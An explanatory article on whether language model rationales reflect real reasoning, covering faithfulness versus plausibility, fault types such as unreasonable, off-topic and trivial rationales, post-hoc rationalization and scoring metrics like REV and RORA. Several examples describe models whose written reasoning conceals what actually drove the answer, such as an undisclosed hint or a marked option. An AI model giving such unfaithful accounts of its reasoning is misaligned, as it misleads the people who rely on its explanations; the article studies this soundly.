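# Do Language Model Rationales Reflect Reasoning or Only Imitate It? Unreasonable, Off-Topic and Trivial Rationales

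## What a rationale is, and four questions to ask of it

A rationale is free text that gives reasons for an answer. Judges write rationales for their rulings, and pupils write them in exams. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write them, usually before the answer. A model asked whether a film review is positive or negative may write a few sentences about the reviewer's complaints and then the word "negative". Researchers call a rationale a chain of thought when it is a series of steps that the model reads as it produces its answer.

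Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define reasoning broadly as the process of drawing conclusions from available information. They distinguish a model's reasoning behaviour (how it reaches a conclusion) from its performance (how often the conclusion is right). A rationale seems to show the behaviour, and sometimes it may. But a language model learns to write by predicting human text, which often gives reasons before conclusions, so it could learn to produce what looks like an argument without using one to reach its conclusion. Some model-written rationales are illogical, miss the point or merely repeat the question. Whether models reason at all is still disputed, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science "far from settled".

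### How models come to write rationales

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. There are three main ways to get it to include reasons in what it writes.

Prompting changes only the model's input. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) placed eight examples with the steps written out before each new maths question, and the model continued the pattern. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems. Models much smaller than about 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning and scored lower than when they answered directly.

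Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. In rationale-augmented fine-tuning, each example contains a question, a rationale and the answer, while label-only fine-tuning leaves out the rationale. Another model often writes the rationales. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write rationales for training sets of 20,000 examples for each of 18 datasets. They kept only the rationales that ended in the correct answer, then trained a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, on these sets.

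A model can also generate the rationales it is trained on. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model attempt many questions, fine-tuned it on the rationales that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. When the model failed a question, they showed it the correct answer and asked for a rationale leading to it. They then removed this hint before training, as if the model had reached the answer unaided. They called this "rationalization", which is an apt word because the model wrote these justifications with the answer already in view.

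In the third method, reinforcement learning, the model practises on questions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that learned this way. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program gave each attempt one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Training then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, including their reasoning. No reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The responses grew longer during training, and accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

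A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI describes its reasoning models in much the same way in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) introduces reasoning models as ones that "show their working".

In these examples of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, training favours a rationale when a correct answer follows it. This selects for text that helps the model answer correctly, if any text does. It doesn't directly select for steps that are logical or that the model actually used to reach the answer.

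### Why writing a step down can help

To produce each token, a model runs a fixed series of calculations over all the text so far: the question, plus whatever the model has already written. The new token joins the text and the model runs again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, put this as a formula. Let f be the function that takes a text and gives the next token, and let fᵏ(x) be the text after k tokens have followed the question x. Then

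fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

where the dot means joining one piece of text to another. Every token the model writes therefore comes back as input, and can serve as a memory from one run to the next.

A worked example from Wei and colleagues shows how written steps can help. Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. To give the total straight away, a model has to multiply 2 by 3 and add 5 within a single run. If it first writes that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls, the 6 becomes part of the input, and the model only has to add 5 and 6. A large model hardly needs help with a sum this small, but longer problems can require more steps than a single run allows. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves this more generally for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer of fixed depth can do little work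 that has to happen in sequence, and written steps let it do more.

The position of the steps also matters. When Wei and colleagues had the model give its answer before the steps, accuracy on GSM8K was about the same as with no steps. This is what we would expect if the steps help because the model reads them before answering.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, give more direct evidence that a model can use a value it has written in its next calculation. They trained a small model to do long multiplication with the working written out, then altered single numbers in the working. In 8493 × 7, the first product is 21, so the carry is 2. When they changed the carry to 4, the model continued from the altered figure and produced 59471 instead of 59451, the mistake a pupil would make after miscopying the carry. The model also ignored some of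 the working. In a sum that included 7967 × 1000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next written digit but did not change the result of that substep. The model seemed to have learned to copy the number when multiplying by 1, and it skipped the digits it had just written.

So one model, writing in one format, can use some of its working and bypass the rest. The probabilities allow for this. If x is the question, z the rationale and y the answer, the chance of the model producing that rationale and that answer is

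P(y, z | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The last term contains both x and z, so the model can use the whole question as well as the rationale when it answers. Nothing in the set-up forces the answer to depend on the rationale. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths, one from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer and a shortcut straight from the prompt to the answer. The chain of thought can look sensible even when the model has taken the shortcut.

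*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that, on certain problems and with suitable training, transformers did better when given rows of meaningless dots in place of a chain of thought. Extra tokens can help by letting the model do more computation, whatever their content. Better accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model used the content of the steps.

### The four questions

Judging a rationale involves at least four separate questions, and people often run them together.

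- Do the steps follow? This is validity: whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it.
- Do they add anything? Informativeness is how much the rationale adds, in support of the answer, beyond the question and the answer themselves. "The review is negative because it expresses a negative opinion" adds nothing.
- Does the answer depend on them? This is causal use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, suggest a simple check: if someone can replace a claim in the chain with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the claim was irrelevant to that answer.
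- Do they name what moved the answer? This is disclosure. A prompt can contain things that sway a model, such as a hint or the order of the options, and the rationale may or may not mention them.

A reader who has only the text can begin to assess validity and informativeness. Causal use and disclosure require separate experiments with access to the model, in which someone changes the rationale or the prompt and checks whether the answer changes. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), in its account of earlier research, similarly distinguishes whether the chain carries the prompt's influence to the answer from whether it reveals which parts of the prompt had that influence.

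An invented example shows how the verdicts can differ. A shop uses a model to sort customer messages into "billing" and "delivery". One message reads, "My parcel came a week late and you still charged me for express shipping." A clerk has written above it, "looks like billing to me". The model writes that the customer paid for a service and did not get it, that the remedy is to refund the fee, and that refunds are a billing matter. It then answers "billing".

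The steps follow logically, and they add something, since neither the message nor the label mentions refunds. Now suppose a tester replaces the rationale with one arguing for "delivery" and the model still answers "billing", but when the tester deletes the clerk's note and lets the model start afresh, it answers "delivery". The rationale was a decent argument, but the answer did not depend on it. The answer depended on the clerk's note, which the rationale left out. If the model had written only "the clerk thinks this is billing, so billing", it would have given a weaker argument but a more accurate account of its answer.

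### Faithful or merely plausible

The standard terms for this contrast predate chain-of-thought prompting. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. The refund argument above is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider that combination possibly the worst case when decisions have legal consequences. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model reached the prediction.

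Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. Raters who don't understand the model can only report whether the explanation convinces them, and anyone who did understand it would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided.

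Causal use and disclosure are two parts of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues divide it more finely. They ask that the steps be relevant to the answer and that the answer depend on them, which together make up causal use. They also ask for completeness, which corresponds to disclosure and means that the chain discloses every critical cause. Their last item, soundness, is close to validity, but they say it is not strictly required because a model can itself reason incorrectly. That seems right, since a faithful account of incorrect reasoning will include the errors.

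One of the two parts can hold without the other, as another example from Barez and colleagues suggests. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the answer is 30 cm. Someone adds a false hint to the prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model may copy this line into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning where the figure came from. Barez and colleagues say the stated steps here are not the real reasons for the conclusion. But the copied line may well affect the answer, since deleting it from the chain could bring the answer back to 30. If so, the model used that step but did not disclose the hint behind it.

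Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a thorough search will find inputs where the two differ. They want to know how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. For example, they say a method might be faithful for classifying sentiment in film reviews but unfaithful for some kinds of question answering.

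### What counts as imitating the form

From here on, a rationale imitates the form of reasoning if it is shaped like an argument but neither helps the model reach its answer nor tells a reader anything about how the model got there. The refund argument is an imitation in this sense, even though its logic is sound. A chain full of mistakes may not be one, because a model that followed a bad step to a bad answer was still reasoning, though badly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) uses "decoration" for something similar, chains of thought that neither improve accuracy nor contain any step the answer needs. Our definition is strict, and many rationales will fall outside it because they help the model or inform the reader to some extent.

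A rationale that ends in a correct answer may still be imitation. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in correct answers and found that two had reached them by coincidence. *FACT-E* (2026) says that flawed steps can often lead to a correct answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4o's answer to a word problem about bananas. The model wrote the equation y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it used the correct value of 140, which could not have come from that equation, and reached the right total without remarking on the change.

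In classification, a correct answer is even weaker evidence of a good rationale, because there are so few answers to choose from. Zhu, Xu and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts per question when collecting rationales. A model guessing at random between two labels has a more than 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts, and whatever text came before the correct guess would pass the filter. GPT-3.5 presumably did better than guessing, but the filter alone could not show that.

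A wrong answer doesn't prove imitation either. Wei and colleagues examined 50 chains with wrong answers and found that 46% were almost correct, with only a calculation slip, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. If a slip in the third line also affects the answer, as the altered carry did in the multiplication experiment, the model was probably using that line. But often a reader can't tell from the text whether a wrong answer came from following a faulty chain or from ignoring it, so Arcuschin and colleagues discarded wrong answers before searching maths and science problems for unfaithful steps.

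## Naming the fault in a rationale: unreasonable, off-topic or trivial

A reader can often identify what is wrong with a rationale even when the text doesn't show whether the model used it. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on rationales from GPT-3.5. They had expected the rationales to do no harm, but accuracy fell on 11 of their 18 datasets. To find out why, they read some of the rationales that came with wrong answers and sorted the faults into types.

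### Where the 100 cases came from

The experiment compared two versions of LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned with the same settings. Label-only fine-tuning raised P(y | x), the probability of the correct answer y given the question x. Rationale-augmented fine-tuning raised P(z, y | x), the probability of both the rationale z and the correct answer given the question. In Winogrande, one of the datasets, the rationales averaged 32 tokens and an answer is usually a single name, so the second version was trained mostly to write rationales.

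GPT-3.5 had written those rationales from a prompt that contained the question, the options and the phrase "Let's think step by step", but not the correct answer. In the test, the rationale-trained version randomly sampled ten rationales for each question, and the most frequent answer was used as its final answer.

Zhu and colleagues then collected 100 questions that the rationale-trained version got wrong and the label-only version got right. They judged 57 of the rationales unreasonable, meaning logically wrong. Another 18 made sense but were off-topic, missing the point that decides the question. The 23 trivial rationales only repeated the question. In the last two, the steps supported one answer but the model gave another.

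These percentages do not measure how often models commit each fault. The sample left out every rationale that ended in a right answer and every question that both versions got wrong. All the rationales came from one 7-billion-parameter model, released in 2023 and far weaker than those in use now. The label-only version had answered all of these questions correctly, so none of them required written steps, at least for a model with that training. Zhu and colleagues say that trivial rationales usually turn up in sentiment and topic classification, so a sample with more of those tasks would presumably contain more trivial rationales. Even if the 100 cases were a random sample of such failures, the margin of error on the 57% would be about ten points either way.

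### Four examples, line by line

Each Winogrande question is a sentence with a blank, and the model chooses which of two names fits. In one, Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because one of them "wakes up late". A person who wakes up late can stay up late, so the name should be Jeffrey. The model wrote, "Jeffrey stays up later to watch TV because the other person wakes up late", and then answered "Hunter". The answer follows from the rationale, but the rationale is mistaken because Hunter waking up late doesn't explain why Jeffrey stays up later.

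Zhu and colleagues use this example for the unreasonable type, where they say models "only mimic the form of reasoning steps". They based this view on reading the rationales and did not test whether the answers depended on them. Their remark may well be wrong about Jeffrey, because if the model took "Hunter" from the line before, it was reasoning from a false step. Zhu and colleagues also describe these rationales as leading directly to wrong answers, and the loss of accuracy went away when they trained on blank rationales instead. If the content of the rationales caused that loss, the model was using that content.

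The off-topic example comes from AG News, a set of news items that the model sorts into World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. The item reports that Sun Microsystems, a computer company, postponed its SunNetwork 2004 user conference. The model wrote that the overarching topic was business, specifically the company's decisions about its conferences, and answered "Business", but the official label is Science and Technology. Nothing in the rationale is false, but according to Zhu and colleagues, it focuses on certain words and ignores the topic itself.

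The example of a trivial rationale concerns the question "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" from TREC, a dataset of short factual questions. The model has to sort the question into one of six classes, and the dataset's label is Human. The model wrote that the question "is about the position played by Willie Davis in baseball", and then, "So it is about an Entity." The first sentence only rephrases the question. The "So" suggests an inference, but the model gives no reason for choosing Entity over any other class.

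The last example is also from Winogrande. In it, Adam was law-abiding and Joseph was a crook, so it was surprising that one of them had a restraining order against him. The model correctly wrote that the sentence implies the law-abiding one had the order, which means Adam, but it answered "Joseph". The rationale describes Adam as "not a crook like Joseph" without naming him, so the only name in it is Joseph. The model may have just copied that name, but one example isn't enough to tell.

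### A way of reading a rationale

A reader can look for these faults by asking four questions in order.

1. Does each step follow from the question and the steps before it? If a step is illogical or contradicts the question, the rationale is unreasonable.
2. Do the steps bear on what separates the candidate answers? It helps to write down the difference between the two likeliest answers first, and then look for it in the rationale.
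3. Do the steps add anything? Cross out whatever already stands in the question or the answer and see what is left.
4. Does the answer match? Cover the final answer and work out which one the steps support.

All four questions are worth asking even when the first reveals a fault. A trivial rationale fails the second question as well as the third, because repeating the original question doesn't help to decide between the answers. If some relevant-looking material remains after the crossing out but doesn't help to decide between the answers either, "off-topic" is the better name.

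The types still overlap. The rationale about Jeffrey adds only "the other person" to the question, which is the answer in different words. The model had filled in the blank and then taken its answer from there, so a reader could fairly call that rationale trivial. The one about Sun is close to trivial too, since it adds to the news item only that a company's decisions are business. In the Willie Davis example, the step from "position" to "Entity" doesn't follow from anything, so the rationale is unreasonable if we read "So" as marking an inference. The restraining-order answer also fails the first question if we count the answer as the last step.

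Zhu and colleagues gave each rationale a single fault type and report no measure of agreement between readers. Another careful reader could easily sort the same 100 rationales differently. Anyone classifying their own data will lose less information by recording every fault in a rationale than by picking one.

### When the right label is a convention

Another problem with both classification examples is that the official label depends on how the dataset was built, so a model could reason well and still choose a different label.

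Li and Roth (2002), in *Learning Question Classifiers*, devised the TREC classes to help computer systems find answers in large collections of documents. Once a system has classified the answer to a question as a person, it can skip every phrase that doesn't refer to one. Each class therefore describes a type of answer, regardless of the question's topic. Li and Roth divided the six classes into 50 finer ones. The Human class contains individuals, groups, descriptions of people, and titles.

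The answer to the Willie Davis question is a fielding position, such as centre field. Micro Focus' *Training File Labels*, software documentation that uses a similar scheme, illustrates the "title" class with the question "What is his position in the company?" The TREC annotators probably treated a position in a baseball team the same way, which would explain the label Human. Few people would guess this from the word "Human", and Entity is a reasonable choice, since it includes classes for sports, terms and "other". A model would also have few examples to learn the convention from. Only 4 of the 1,000 questions that Li and Roth tabulated in their longer 2004 version belong to the title class.

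Zhu and colleagues made the fault harder to name by prompting GPT-3.5 to choose each question's topic from a list that included "Human being", without mentioning answer types. Under that prompt, one could reason that the Willie Davis question is about Willie Davis, who is a human being. That rationale would have led to the official label, so the filter would have kept it for training even though it was based on a misunderstanding of what the label means.

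Some TREC questions have no single right class. Li and Roth say there is "no completely clear boundary between classes" and give the example "What is bipolar disorder?", which could call for a definition or a disease. Those finer classes fall under different main classes, Description and Entity. The annotators still had to choose one class per question, according to their own understanding. Li and Roth let their classifier return a shortlist of classes when it was unsure. On 500 test questions, its first choice matched the official main class 91% of the time, and the shortlist included the official class 98.8% of the time. In 39 of its 45 misses, then, the official class was on the shortlist but not at the top, and some of the classifier's first choices in those cases were presumably defensible.

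AG News has no annotators' judgements of this kind. *Text Understanding from Scratch*, the 2015 paper that describes the dataset, started from a corpus of 496,835 already categorized news articles and kept only the titles and descriptions of those in the four largest categories. Each label is the article's category in that corpus, and the title and description may not be enough to determine it.

For the Sun item, "business" is a sensible answer, even though it is the wrong one for this dataset. Webster (2004), writing in *developerWorks*, called the SunNetwork conference "firmly rooted in Sun's commercial interests".

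Other classifiers also confuse Business with Science and Technology. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) examined 475 mistakes that one model made on AG News, and 55% were swaps between these two categories. Some of the articles mentioned Google or Intel alongside earnings reports and stock symbols, and the paper calls their true class "a bit ambiguous". In *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022), an expert examined Business articles that a model had labeled Science and Technology, and many were about technology companies. The overlap doesn't seem to depend on the classifier. When *Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora* (2025) grouped the articles by similarity of meaning, World and Sports each formed a separate branch, while the other two categories shared one. *NatCat* (2020), which covers AG News and other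 topic datasets, reports that people also mostly confuse closely related categories.

A model trained on thousands of labels without rationales can learn that news about Sun Microsystems usually goes under Science and Technology. It can learn this convention without an argument for it, and perhaps there isn't one. A model that first writes about what "business" means may then choose a different label. If the corpus had filed the Sun item under Business, the same rationale would have looked fine, so whether it counts as "off-topic" depends partly on the label.

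Before naming a fault, it helps to check whether a well-informed person could reach the official label from the text and instructions. Better instructions can help. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) prompts for the newspaper section where an AG News article would likely appear, which is closer to what the labels record. This problem doesn't affect the two Winogrande examples, because any reader can work out the answers from the sentences.

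### The same faults behind right answers

Zelikman and colleagues had already catalogued faulty rationales in 2022 while developing STaR, a method for training a model on its own successful rationales. Their examples come from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday five-option questions, and all have correct final answers. The table matches each of five of their patterns with the closest fault from the 100 cases.

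| Pattern | What the model wrote | Closest fault |
|---|---|---|
| Question implies answer | Learning about science would increase knowledge, so the answer is "increased knowledge" | Trivial |
| Begging the question | The answer must be something that would make the singer stumble, so it is "stumble" | Trivial |
| Exercise to the reader | The answer must be a place to gain knowledge other than school or text; it is "meeting" | Trivial |
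| Red herring | A small dog is barking up something; squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is "tree" | Off-topic |
| Hint short-cutting | People can wait for flights at an airport, so the answer is "train station" | Answer does not match the steps |

These three labels only loosely fit the faults that Zelikman and colleagues list. Begging the question is logically valid, because a claim follows from itself, so a reader who checked only for validity would accept it. Another of the red herrings is better called unreasonable than off-topic. The question was how John's feet touched the ground when he ran very fast, and the model wrote that the answer must be a way of running different from John's. Zelikman and colleagues also list rationales that assert facts missing from the question. When asked what might happen to a bottle after someone hurt a hand hitting it, the model assumed what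 it had to show by writing that the bottle was broken, and chose "breaking".

The hint example shows most clearly that an answer can come from something other than the written steps. The question was where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. During training, some prompts had marked the correct option, and the model had apparently learned that the marked option was always right. It made a case for the airport but then gave the marked answer, the train station. Zelikman and colleagues call that official answer surprising and the question ambiguous, so the model's written argument was arguably better than the label.

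Trivial and off-topic rationales can accompany right answers, so finding one next to a wrong answer doesn't show that it caused the mistake. A rationale that tells a reader nothing may also still have helped the model. Zelikman and colleagues say that rationales in which the question implies the answer don't explain the answer to people but are "perhaps useful to the model".

People write trivial rationales too. In the explanations that human workers wrote for CommonsenseQA, Zelikman and colleagues found "This word was most relevant" more than 150 times and one sentence about rivers flowing through valleys over 400 times. When they asked 20 people to rank explanations of correct answers, the participants were 74% more likely to prefer the trained model's explanations to the human ones. They thought this showed how hard it is to get good rationales out of people, and didn't conclude that the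 model explained things as well as a person can. Some of these questions also leave very little to explain.

### How training can teach such text

A model can learn to write trivial rationales by copying its first examples. Zelikman and colleagues gave their model ten worked examples to start from, most of which open by saying what the answer "must be". One asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. Its rationale says that the answer should be the place where groceries go before checking out, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense for holding groceries. This adds very little to the question.

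Keeping only rationales that lead to correct answers still lets many flawed ones through. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that these rationales are better than those leading to incorrect answers. This worked fairly well in arithmetic, where a mistake in the working was extremely likely to produce a wrong sum. On CommonsenseQA, however, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple rules such as picking the option most similar in meaning to the question raise this to about 30% without any reasoning. The problem is worse with only two options, and Zelikman and colleagues left open how to filter out bad reasoning in such cases.

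Zhu and colleagues allowed GPT-3.5 ten attempts, which weakens the filter even with TREC's six classes, where random guessing would succeed at least once 84% of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues added randomness to the model's writing to collect more rationales, they got more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. Models trained on these rationales did worse, and in arithmetic the written working became meaningless.

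The filter probably also removes some useful examples. If GPT-3.5 could not guess an odd label in ten attempts, the question was dropped from the rationale-augmented training set. The conventions that are hardest to guess, such as counting a baseball position as Human, would then have the fewest rationales to learn from.

Zhu and colleagues checked the quality of their training data by taking 20 rationales from each dataset and using GPT-4o, a stronger model, to judge whether the steps were helpful for getting the correct answer. It approved 359 out of 360. But GPT-4o was given the correct answer, and helpfulness is an easy standard to meet, because a rationale that restates the question and points to the right label could pass. In the one rejected case, a customer had written that one program was so easy to use that they had no use for another program bundled with it. The dataset labelled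 the sentiment negative, and the rationale reached that label by treating the unused program as a bad experience. GPT-4o rejected the rationale because the customer might simply not have needed the other program. A human reviewer overruled the objection, but it seems fair.

A different problem arises when the model is given the answer before it writes the rationale. The GPT-3.5 rationales did not have this problem, but Zelikman and colleagues gave their model the answers to questions it had failed. In the notation above, such a rationale comes from P(z | x, y), while a rationale for a new question has to come from P(z | x). Adding these rationales still raised accuracy in their CommonsenseQA experiment, from 68.8% to 72.5%.

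Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this mismatch more closely in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They argue that a model trained on backward rationales learns a confident, direct style that suits a writer who already knows the answer. This style tends to fail on unfamiliar problems, where the model has to explore. They measured a rationale's dependence on the answer in three ways.

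The simplest, lexical anchoring, counts how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the rationale, leaving out words that were already in the question. Trajectory anchoring measures how much seeing the answer helps the model to predict its own next token. It is the average, over all the tokens in the rationale, of

H(next token | x, z so far) − H(next token | x, y, z so far)

where H is entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. A high value means that the answer was steering the writing throughout, even if the rationale never mentions it.

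The third measure, probabilistic anchoring, asks how far the finished rationale gives the answer away:

[ℓ(y | x, z) − ℓ(y | x)] / [−ℓ(y | x)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Suppose the answer is one token, with a probability of 1/4 given the question alone and 1/2 once the model has read the rationale. In base 2, ℓ rises from −2 to −1, so the score is 0.5, meaning that the rationale has removed half of the initial uncertainty. Good reasoning also makes the right answer easier to predict, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, so a score is suspicious only when it is disproportionately high. This measure would be hard to interpret for a classification task, because almost any rationale that argues for a label makes that label more likely.

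To keep answers from leaking into rationales for general chat questions, Peng and colleagues told a small Qwen reasoning model not to reveal the answer until the end. Fewer of the answer's words appeared in the rationales, but trajectory anchoring increased. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer in order to avoid it, much as people told not to think of something find it hard to stop. Training on these rationales also led to worse results on later tasks. A reader who checked only for leaked answers would have mistaken the rationales for an improvement.

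The paper's method has the model write an outline first. Each step in the outline has a tag, such as "planning", "inference" or "backtrack", and a short description without specific values, such as "calculate the ratio". The model then writes the full rationale from the outline. This lowered all three measures, although the model could still see the answer at both stages. A version that trained the model to produce the outline itself scored up to 10 points higher than the versions meant to hide the answer.

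## Measuring whether a rationale is valid and adds anything

A reader can check one rationale by crossing out whatever it repeats, but a dataset may hold thousands, so researchers have tried to automate the work. They usually score informativeness by measuring how much a rationale helps a second model predict the answer. They check validity with programs that test individual steps, or by asking a language model to judge the rationale.

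### Why stating the answer scores well

Two older scores rely on a proxy, a separate model that predicts the answer with and without the rationale. Rationale quality, from Wiegreffe and colleagues (2021), is the proxy's accuracy with the rationale minus its accuracy without it. For a single question, the score is 1 if the rationale turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, from Hase and colleagues (2020), is similar, but the proxy predicts the original model's answer, right or wrong.

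A rationale can earn a point just by containing the answer. If the proxy has to choose the town known for disco from five options, "The answer is Rio de Janeiro" helps it at least as much as a paragraph about Rio. Leakage-adjusted simulatability tries to correct for this by separating the rationales that give the answer away from those that don't, averaging the scores within each group, and then averaging the two results.

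Even with the correction, trivial rationales can still score higher than detailed human explanations. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested the correction on ECQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options and detailed human explanations. The human explanations scored 0.365, sentences that merely joined the question to the answer scored 0.425, and bare statements of the answer scored 0.506.

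Both scores are also coarse. If the proxy can already answer the question, no rationale can raise the score above zero, so a zero doesn't show whether the rationale supported the answer. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) applied both scores to 250 rationales written by GPT-3, and more than half of the results were zero on each.

### Comparing a rationale with a trivial one

Chen and colleagues instead proposed REV, a score that measures what a rationale adds to a deliberately trivial one. A program creates this trivial baseline, b, by joining each question x and its answer y into a single sentence. For example, if the question is where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

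Two evaluator models then try to recover the answer. The first, g′, reads only the baseline. The second, g, reads the rationale r as well. Both are copies of a language model called T5 Large, fine-tuned on correct answers and human-written rationales. The score is

REV(x, y, r) = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y)

where g′[b](y) is the probability that g′ gives to the answer y after reading b, and g[r, b](y) is the probability that g gives to it after reading both texts. The baseline contains the answer, but the evaluators don't see the question or the options separately. They have to work out which words in the sentence were the answer, so the first probability can be well below 1.

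Suppose that g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.60. The numbers and rationales here are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Rationale | Probability from g | REV |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms spoil quickly in warm air, and a refrigerator is cold. | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Mushrooms can be kept fresh in a refrigerator. | 0.60 | 0 |
| Mushrooms grow in damp woodland. | 0.30 | −0.69 |

A positive score means the rationale adds support for the answer, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it supports a different answer.

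On ECQA, the human rationales averaged 0.79. Chen and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate rationales from four sources. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers did, while the two older scores swapped two of them.

REV can't exceed −log g′[b](y), because a probability can't exceed 1 and so log g[r, b](y) can't exceed 0. In the mushroom example, the limit is 0.51. If g′ had already given y a probability of 99% from the baseline alone, the limit would be 0.01, and even an excellent rationale would look trivial. This is a serious problem for classification, because a baseline such as "This review is negative" contains one of only two possible labels, and an evaluator can easily find it.

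The ceiling may also have affected the paper's own result for e-SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence implies another. Human rationales there averaged only 0.08. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to the rationales, most of which follow a template such as "A implies B". But the baselines for this task also contain a statement that one sentence implies or contradicts the other, which nearly reveals the label, so better rationales might have scored low too.

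Some trivial rationales score well on REV. One question asks what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, and a model answered "get tired". Its rationale only turned the question into a statement and added "if you are getting tired", yet it scored 1.36, far above the human average. Jiang and colleagues found a likely reason when they used the question itself as the rationale and it scored 0.436. An evaluator that can compare the question with the sentence joining the question and answer can identify the answer from the words that were added.

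### Taking out the giveaway words

Jiang and colleagues use the term "label leakage" for rationales that restate or paraphrase the answer and so give the evaluator a shortcut. Their method, RORA, trains the evaluator to ignore the leaked words. Deleting them would leave gaps that hint at the answer. In English, for example, a gap before the main verb often means a "not" was removed.

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. It is too simple to follow an argument, so the words it relies on are probably giveaways.
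2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer and leaves most of the rest alone. Each rationale now has one version that hints at "true" and another that hints at "false", but both keep the original correct answer as their label.
3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty that pushes it towards a way of predicting that works equally well on each of them. The giveaway words no longer help, so it has to use the rest of the rationale.

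The score is then log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x). The first probability comes from this evaluator and the second from a model given only the question.

The table shows how four kinds of rationale scored on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human-written facts for it are that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The columns use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

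| Rationale | Rationale quality | Leakage-adjusted simulatability | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.406 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.406 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Only RORA scores both sets of facts higher than both trivial rationales, and adding the answer to the facts barely changes its score. Leakage-adjusted simulatability is undefined in two rows because every rationale there revealed the answer, which left one of the metric's groups empty. RORA's scores also correlated better with human ratings of individual rationales, at a modest 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV.

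Neither paper tested its score on sentiment or topic labels, and RORA could work poorly on them. If a rationale says that the reviewer found the plot dull, a very simple model can predict "negative" from the word "dull". RORA might then treat "dull" as a giveaway, although it is the best evidence in the rationale.

### What a high score can hide

These scores don't measure whether a rationale is true. Chen and colleagues used loosely related sentences from a knowledge base as rationales. For a question about where to put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 on REV, almost as much as the human rationale's 0.48. In another test, they added noise to a model's input. When asked again about a day of housework, the model chose "backache", which was not the official answer. Its rationale, that backache is being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line,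 scored 1.33.

A good score doesn't mean the answer is right, either. Rationales from GPT-3 averaged 0.92 and those from LaMDA, an older Google model, averaged 0.99, but GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%.

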